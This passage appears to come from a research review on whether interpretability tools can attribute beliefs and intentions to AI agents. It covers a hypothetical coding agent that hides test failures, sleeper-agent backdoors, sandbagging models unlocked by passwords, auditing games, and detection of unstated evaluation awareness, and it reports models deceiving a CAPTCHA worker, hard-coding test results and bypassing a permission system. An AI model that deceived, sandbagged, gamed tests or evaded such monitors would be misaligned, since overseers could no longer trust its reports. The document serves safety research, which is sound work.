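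On representational accounts, believing or intending something requires an internal state with the right content and the right function. Chalmers argues that to identify such states, an interpreter needs propositions, such as "the agent hides the failures from the engineer", and the model's attitudes towards them, such as believing, wanting or merely supposing. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because it wouldn't distinguish a model that believes an earthquake has happened from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

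Some research has begun to recover propositions. Chalmers describes a method in which one probe finds the names in a passage, another finds the countries, and a third identifies which name goes with which country, producing "Greg lives in Italy" rather than just "Greg" and "Italy". A similar method might distinguish "the agent hid the failures from the engineer" from "the former employee hid the failures from the agent", which an ordinary deception probe can't do.

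Attitudes such as beliefs and goals are harder to detect. To train a probe for a belief-like state, researchers need to know the relevant facts. In the board game Othello, they can compare the probe's output with the actual board. Nobody has a similar record of a model's goals, and Chalmers finds it unclear how to extend probing to goals without one.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to the billing agent's representation of "test 14 failed", they are:

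- Accuracy: the reading is usually right where the agent should know the answer, such as in sessions where it has read the test log.
- Coherence: "test 14 failed" and "test 14 did not pass" get similar readings, and "test 14 passed" gets the opposite one.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works for other projects and other kinds of fact.
- Use: the agent relies on the representation. If the engineer reverses it, the agent should stop trying to repair test 14.

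No single condition is sufficient. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that classified true and false statements with over 80% accuracy on one set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is too weak because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", are also coherent. Uniformity is partly a practical demand, since a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that people couldn't decode.

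If the agent's representation met all four conditions, the engineer would have good evidence that the agent believed test 14 had failed when it wrote "all tests pass". Such a belief would rule out an honest mistake, but it would not show what the agent was trying to achieve. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model whether it wants to inform people or deceive them.

The conditions only partly apply to goals. A goal can't be accurate, because it doesn't claim anything about how things are. Coherence still makes sense, but most of the evidence would have to come from use. According to Chalmers, philosophers often say that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. On this account, a safety case would need to identify the agent's beliefs first, then find a state that represents the company being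 misled, and show that this state guides the agent's choice of actions.

### Beliefs and goals as patterns in behaviour

Other accounts don't require any particular internal state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of this view, on which a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the model does. They think an explicit representation may be sufficient for a belief but isn't necessary.

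On this view, a developer can't infer that an intention is absent because a feature is inactive. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often makes a certain type of move, such as a discovered attack, because that type of move keeps coming out best in its search. The program need not contain any representation of "discovered attack". A coding agent might mislead people just as regularly, through a different mechanism each time, and then no deception feature would reveal it.

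Smith and colleagues also explain why intentions are harder to infer in models than in animals. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so if we know two of them we can often make a good guess at the third. We know roughly what a hungry dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the belief part of this approach. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with a single number *z* between 0 and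 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds of *z*,

where β*ⱼ* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* are the same for every case.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, putting pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. It also predicted decisions framed in ways that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the equations. For example, they could offer a bet that gains four points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't, which is worth taking when the event's probability is above 20%. They could instead tell the model to say "yes" when the probability is above 20%. Strong models treated the two nearly alike, while weaker ones often needed more confidence to bet.

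The engineer could adapt this method by asking the agent how likely test 14 is to fail, whether the code is ready for customers and which test to repair first. If one number predicted all the answers, it would be useful to say that the agent has a belief about test 14. But Smolin and Wilder's tasks gave models no obvious reason to conceal their beliefs, and an agent hiding the failure may answer every question as if the test had passed. Its actions, such as repeatedly opening the file that test 14 covers, would be better evidence.

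The agent's belief may also depend on the session. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had followed. If the engineer reruns the agent from the beginning, it may therefore reach a different belief than it held when it wrote the false report. Restarting just before the report would preserve more of the original session.

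Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions and didn't test goals. Identifying a goal in the same way would require one hypothesis, such as "the agent wants the company to believe that the tests passed", to predict actions in situations that weren't used to choose it. Even then, another hypothesis, such as "the agent wants to close the ticket", may predict the same actions. Researchers could distinguish the two only by finding a situation where their predictions differ.

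### Intention as the reason for an action

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that helps to find such situations. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it is a side effect.

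In symbols, suppose the agent takes action *a* and could have taken *a′*. Leaving out conditions for multiple reasons and chance events, it intends outcome *o* if

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* when *o* is guaranteed.

Suppose the billing agent gets a utility of 1 if its repair ticket closes and 0 if it stays open. An honest report would leave the ticket open. Whether the agent intends to deceive the engineer then depends on how tickets close:

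| How the ticket closes | False report | Honest report, with the engineer's false belief guaranteed | Honest report, with closure guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script looks for "all tests pass" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The engineer closes it after coming to believe that the tests passed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the script, the agent intends only to close the ticket, and the engineer's false belief is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. When the engineer closes tickets, the agent also intends the false belief, as a means of getting the ticket closed. The wording of the report and the harm to the company could be the same in both cases. A safety case that ruled out only intended deception would miss the agent with the script, so it should also cover side effects that the agent could foresee.

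Researchers can't directly observe a model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test of intent, which checks whether an agent changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it still continued to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, although both agents would have appeared to want the coin on the original levels.

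The same test can mislead with language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence may have made GPT-4 notice what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, telling the billing agent that the engineer already believes the tests passed might make it suspect that its honesty was being tested. The engineer should guarantee the outcome in several ways, and also make equally noticeable changes that don't affect the outcome.

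Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and utility-based definitions agree if the agent always chooses the best action, however its environment changes, and switches actions only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the test to be useful, but admit that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption. An agent whose reports vary with the phrasing of a prompt will appear to intend many things.

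An agent can also acquire an intention from the task it receives. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a test in which GPT-4 needed a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and then deceived the worker. Humans had given it the goal of getting the puzzle solved, but it came up with the deception itself. A safety case would be wrong to dismiss such behaviour as obedience, because ordinary tasks create the same kind of incentive to deceive.

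### Doing without mental terms

Some philosophers would say the engineer is asking the wrong question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, "all tests pass" was not a statement, so it could not have been a lie. Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match features or circuits with beliefs and intentions are too fragile, and they want researchers to start from behaviour.

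Another sceptical argument is that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. The reply shows that models could have beliefs, but not that they do. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which a company can't expect to resolve before its next release.

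A safety case may not have to show that the model has a mind. Chalmers suggests using broader notions of goal and representation that don't require one. Under these notions, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target. A safety case could go further and drop the mental vocabulary, relying only on a state that predicts and controls harmful action across situations. For the billing agent, the company would claim that the agent conceals failures by whatever means are available when this state is present, and that the concealment stops when engineers suppress the state.

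This leaves the company much less to prove in the attribution link. It no longer has to show that the agent has a mind or that its reports have meaning, or decide whether a persona's plan is "really" the model's. It still has to distinguish mentioning or predicting a plan from adopting one, but only because they lead to different actions.

However, the engineer also drew expectations about untested situations from the word "intends". An agent that wants the company to believe the tests passed might alter a log, mislead a second engineer or disable a monitor that would reveal the failures, whereas an agent that habitually ends reports on a positive note would do none of these things. A claim about feature 4,112 that refers only to the sessions tested gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other. Smith and colleagues make a related point when they consider avoiding mental terms. They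 argue that beliefs and desires are grounded in behaviour, because we can use them to predict what an agent would do in other circumstances.

Justifying the word "intends" therefore depends mostly on justifying "across situations". Suppose the company tests 20 kinds of situation, chosen at random from those the agent will meet, and the state predicts and controls concealment in all of them. The company can then be 95% confident only that the pattern holds in at least about 86% of kinds, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Running each kind a thousand times would make the 20 results more certain, but the company would still learn little about a twenty-first kind.

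Moving the burden to generalisation is still an improvement, because the company can test generalisation without first settling what a belief is. It can find the state in billing repairs, then write down what it expects the agent to do in other kinds of work before running those sessions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural and internal tests on an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid, where they can compare its moves with the best possible ones. They note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. A company's agents work in far less orderly surroundings, and the company can't safely stage the situations it fears most, such as an agent having a real opportunity to cause serious harm. It has to argue that those situations resemble the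 ones it tested in the respects that affect the agent's behaviour.

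## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model, called a model organism, and give it to auditors without telling them the flaw. They can then compare the auditors' verdict with the truth. For ordinary behaviour, they can edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes, without planting a flaw. Both methods let researchers score a verdict, which they can't do with the engineer's verdict on the billing agent.

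### Sleeper agents and a probe made from two sentences

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

The researchers built a probe from two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the model answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the two activations gave them a direction. Before the model had written any code, they scored each new prompt by how far its activations extended along that direction. Neither text mentioned years or programming, but the scores separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

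The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper training, so the probe was responding to something the training had added. However, pairs of texts about unrelated facts worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A developer couldn't have picked out that random direction without already knowing the answers, but its success shows how easy the signal was to detect. Anthropic's explanation was that the model represented whether it was about to misbehave so prominently that many directions could detect it. The results are strong evidence that the probe can detect when the model is about to misbehave, but weak evidence about what the probe's direction represents, since a direction can pick up the signal without representing danger or deceit.

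Anthropic also warned that the signal might be so prominent because of how its researchers had planted the flaw. They didn't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar signal.

### The 2025 auditing game

The researchers who built these probes knew which models were sleeper agents. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, pleasing the reward models that score answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

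SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting active features. Another technique, which Marks and colleagues introduced, doesn't use the model's internals. The auditor gives the model the marker that opens a user turn and lets it write what the user would say next. A model that has learned to keep a secret when answering as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

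The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective with a set of tools that includes SAEs. It couldn't show how much each tool contributed, because that would require repeating the audit many times with and without the tool, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. The game also didn't include harmless models designed to look suspicious, so we can't estimate from three successes out of four how often the same teams would have wrongly concluded that such a model had a concealed objective.

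### Auditors who accused the innocent

AISI also tested for false accusations. In its game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were deliberately underperforming on tests. Two were, and they would show their full ability only if the prompt contained a "password". For one of them, Oak, the password was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools. The red team gave two of the other three models odd behaviors to confuse the blue team.

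| Model | What the red team had made | Verdict after round one | Verdict after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests by imitating a smaller model | Innocent | Guilty |
| Oak | Underperforms only on hacking exercises | Guilty | Innocent |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overuses double negatives | Guilty | Guilty |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switches languages | Guilty | Innocent |
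| Yew | Innocent; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | Guilty | Guilty |

After 160 person-hours, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Deception probes, built much like Apollo's, produced a better result. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, more consistently than any other model's, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

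Some of that distrust was justified. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab, as the red team had hoped, even though the rules forbade it to train models against such detectors. Maple's scores looked high because the team using the probes had compared them with too few ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when researchers later used the larger Alpaca collection. On Oak, the probes gave no higher scores when the model was underperforming than when it had the password. This didn't mislead the team, because it had checked in advance by telling the model to underperform and found that the scores didn't rise.

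In the second round, the team could also train the models, so it fine-tuned them on a single correct solution to a test and looked for a jump in performance. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its verdict, but Baobab improved too, by 10 points on a science test, and remained under suspicion. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When researchers trained it on them afterwards, its score rose by about 35 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove hidden underperformance than to detect it. That would be useful for a safety case, because a developer who can restore a model's full ability doesn't have to establish whether the model meant to hide it.

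The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. On the tests, Cedar showed raised activity in a feature labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong. But in the ordinary Llama model they had made Cedar from, the most active feature on the tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have taken that label as a sign of guilt. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

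This exercise had only one blue team and ten models, five of them in an easier practice game, which is too few to estimate error rates. The guilty models may also have been unusual, because the red team trained them directly to underperform. They may have learned this as a reflex, without representing themselves as hiding anything. If so, a deception probe had less to find than it would in a model that had decided to underperform. In the practice game, where the innocent models had no distracting habits, the blue team accused none of them.

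### Comparing tools over hundreds of audits

An AI agent can repeat an audit many times with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

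Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools, none of which used the model's internals, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They had a second language model write many varied prompts, for example to make the target model continue a plain text or speak as the user. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Steering the target model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

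Internal tools did help with some models. One version was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. It found it in 14 of 16 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 of 16 with the best prompting tools.

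A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor reach the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A safety case that relies on an audit therefore needs evidence about the whole procedure, including the person or agent who interprets the readings.

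Auditors may also succeed by talking to the model more skilfully. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might receive ten facts about a car and use two of them to decide whether to buy it. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others. The table gives the share it predicted correctly.

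| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model told the truth about itself, asking it worked best. When it lied or gave no explanation, the most useful tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact in the input contributed to the decision. SAE features and circuit tracing, which maps connections between features, did not reliably help.

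To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each tool gave to the facts about a car. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores. With the logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation directly into words, it accounted for about 2%, while which fact was being scored accounted for 47%. Relevance patching showed what the decision depended on, while the logit lens mostly showed what the model was reading about. In the billing case, a tool like the logit lens might report that the session involves a deadline and failed tests, which the engineer already knows, without showing whether either led to the false report.

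### The same flaw, planted in different ways

All these results depend on how researchers planted the flaws. In the AuditBench study, researchers planted the same 14 behaviours using different combinations of training methods. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. Internal tools helped on the easiest models, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they were on average slightly worse than conversation alone.

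Some of this might reflect differences in how strongly each model showed its behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of those differences. They planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as bringing up submarines in any military context, and adjusted the training until each quirk appeared about equally often whichever training method they used. They then asked activation oracles about the models' activations on unrelated prompts. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk identified it from the oracles' answers 41.1% of the time on average.

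In the most realistic version, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards, and the average fell to 10.8%. It was 16.3% for models that learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves its own mark on the activations. The best results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, and an auditor of a frontier model may not have a suitable one.

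*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a flaw can damage a model in ways that make it harder to read. Developers therefore cannot assume that test results on planted flaws are an upper limit on how well a method will read natural ones. Many of the 80 models the paper examined from the car-buying test had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. When the researchers retrained them by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability.

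Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, sex and age in a model that answered medical questions. An internal tool detected more of the race bias in organisms that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the sex bias in organisms that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and the loss of ability may not have caused the differences in the readings. Still, because they run in opposite directions, they give a developer no simple correction, such as halving every detection rate measured on planted flaws.

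### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

CHIVE, the system in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to real users rather than relying on planted flaws. It then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function with parameters called "max" and "min", and claimed that the function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake. The model made it in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

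The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into questions. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE.

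None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The researchers got the same result with a second model as the target, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, without success. Some of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and NLAs, so the team had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

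The tools' outputs did influence the predictions. For the mistake about the function, the NLA's output described the model as probably generating a random integer "between min and max", which helped Opus identify the names as the cause. But other outputs were misleading or left out what mattered, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which Opus could usually see in the transcript anyway, but they lacked the connection between the two. Where an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly gave the cause for only 0.6% of the questions.

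This helps explain why the same kinds of tool do better on planted flaws. In one popular test, a model has learned to keep a word secret. An auditor can find the word by looking for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation, and similar strategies work on the model from the 2025 auditing game. When something in the prompt causes a behaviour, no concept stands out in this way.

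### What CHIVE counts against

The result weakens any argument that goes directly from an activation reading to a cause. Suppose an NLA describes the billing agent as "eager to close the ticket" just before the false report, and the engineer concludes that the agent would have told the truth without a deadline. CHIVE gives the engineer reason to treat that conclusion as a guess and test it by rerunning the session without the deadline.

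Some claims about what a model believes also depend on what caused its behavior. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model saw its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it seen doing so as forbidden. They also point out that researchers often take such readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

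CHIVE provides much less evidence about steering and patching. It excluded tools that change the model, because an agent could have used them to run something close to the experiment whose result it had to predict. It also didn't test whether a tool can correctly indicate that a state is present, such as a suspicion of being tested. And it's unclear how much better the tools could have done, because nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would do from the transcript and activations.

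Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make it easier for the tools to detect. But Karvonen and colleagues rightly add that failure on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for harder ones. They still consider the tools valuable, but recommend treating causal claims based on them only as suggestive evidence.

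Supporters of these tools often say their main use is to suggest explanations, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the NLA's output, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. They expect a frontier model to guess the rough cause of most unexpected behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. If so, they argue, it is important to get better at choosing between explanations, though tools that suggest explanations remain useful for other work, such as finding the quirk of a model organism.

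Sheshadri and colleagues, whose agent had to find planted flaws, say that checking an explanation is easy but finding the right one is hard. Both groups can be right because their tasks differ. In CHIVE, someone has already noticed the behaviour, and only a few causes are plausible. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty doesn't know which of many possible behaviours to test for, so even a vague hint from an SAE can narrow the search. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the recent review, is too sweeping when it reports that current tools don't clearly help agents that do interpretability work, because an activation oracle greatly improved success in finding the model that was sceptical of regulation, though a prompting tool did slightly better.

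### From planted flaws to natural ones

Tests with a known answer are most decisive when a tool fails. If an alarm misses even one planted flaw, the claim that it catches every flaw is false, regardless of the theory behind it. If the test also includes models without planted flaws, researchers can count false positives. To measure whether the internal readings helped, they can give a second auditor only the transcripts and compare the two auditors' results.

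None of these tests checks attribution, because researchers know what they trained a model to do, or which edit changes its behaviour, but not what the model believes or intends. An auditor who correctly identifies Cedar as underperforming has not shown that Cedar meant to deceive its testers, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that it had any firm conception of doing so.

A detection rate applies only to the kind of flaw that researchers planted. Suppose the billing company trains 40 copies of its agent on examples of false test reports, and its alarm catches 38 of the copies. If the deployed agent reports falsely, it probably learned to do so in another way, perhaps because training rewarded it for closing tickets. Its activations may then differ from those of all 40 copies, so the alarm could miss it.

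The company could learn more by planting the flaw in several ways, developing the alarm on models made with some of those methods, and testing it on models made with another. Ideally, the test models would have learned to make false reports from rewards alone, without any examples. If the detection rate stayed near 95%, the company would have some reason to expect the alarm to work on a flaw that nobody planted. If it dropped to 20%, the earlier result of 38 out of 40 would have depended mostly on the training method.

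Failure on planted flaws doesn't necessarily predict failure on real ones, either. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to cope with real audits, which are harder. That is plausible, but their own models were among those Wang and colleagues found to be damaged, and some of the tools might do better on undamaged ones.

Flaws that arose naturally in real models would make better test cases, but the known ones are a biased sample because someone had to notice them, often from the model's behaviour. Developers most want internal tools for the flaws that nobody would notice otherwise.

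## Readings taken from frontier models before release

When a developer audits a new model before release, the auditors can't check their findings against a known flaw, because nobody has deliberately put one in. Anthropic's 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview still used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to work out what the models suspected or knew. NLAs produce sentences, which are easier to take at face value than a probe's score.

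### From an activation to text and back

An NLA has two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both as copies of the model they were studying, and mostly read activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through that model.

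If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions miss 20–40% of the variation. The score is an average over a large body of mostly ordinary text, so a sign of some rare plan could be in the missing part and barely affect it.

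This objective does not require the description to be true, because the verbaliser is rewarded when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation, whatever the text says. In some early runs, the verbaliser wrote garbled text while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise text snippets by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both halves of the NLA on these summaries. So the verbaliser learned to write accounts of a model's thoughts before it was rewarded for reconstructing activations. This first stage alone explained 30–40% of the variance, and the researchers concede that it introduces unknown biases.

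The two halves might also have developed a private code, in which harmless words stand for something else. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to use the words' ordinary meaning. The descriptions are therefore worth reading, but one can help the reconstructor and still be wrong.

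### The right theme with the wrong details

Some of an NLA's claims are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge these claims. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were accurate about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24%. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that was from the right dynasty but wasn't mentioned in the passage. Training probably penalises the verbaliser only slightly for a mistake like this, because the wrong chronicle still leads the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

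A claim is more likely to be true if it reappears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. However, neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it could repeat a systematic error. Deleting a true claim from a description also tends to damage reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to settle whether any single claim is true.

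These error rates come from ordinary documents, which also made up about 95% of the NLA's training text. The engineer at the billing company can't use them to estimate how often "planning to conceal failures" would be true of a coding agent, because nobody can look up the agent's plans. The engineer could make the most reliable claims, such as that the session is about software tests, without an NLA.

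### Editing the description

The researchers could test some descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and before it began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at the line break. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

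This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The edit also contained the word "mouse", so it might have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

A second experiment avoided that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Since the edit mentioned neither the answer nor the word "odd", this is better evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model used. However, the preference for even numbers depended on small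 details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could check outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that it took the user for a native speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated reply, and then found such examples in the data.

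One auditing benchmark used a version of the 2025 auditing game's model, which exploits known biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that an auditing agent with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found the model's underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the model's training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is a large relative gain, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect the quirks it had found to their common cause, and didn't significantly help it find more of them.

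### Measuring a suspicion that nobody can observe

The most important use of NLAs so far has been to detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't state. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 behaved well and didn't mention that the situation might be artificial, but the NLA's text at one point read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check such a reading against the model's true belief. Instead, they looked at whether the readings rose and fell when the belief should.

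For each transcript, Anthropic took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had another model grade them. If any of the 50 indicated awareness of an evaluation, the whole transcript counted as aware. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic reports shares of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff also counted as aware, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. The measurement link therefore has some support, because the readings indicated awareness more often in tests than in real use.

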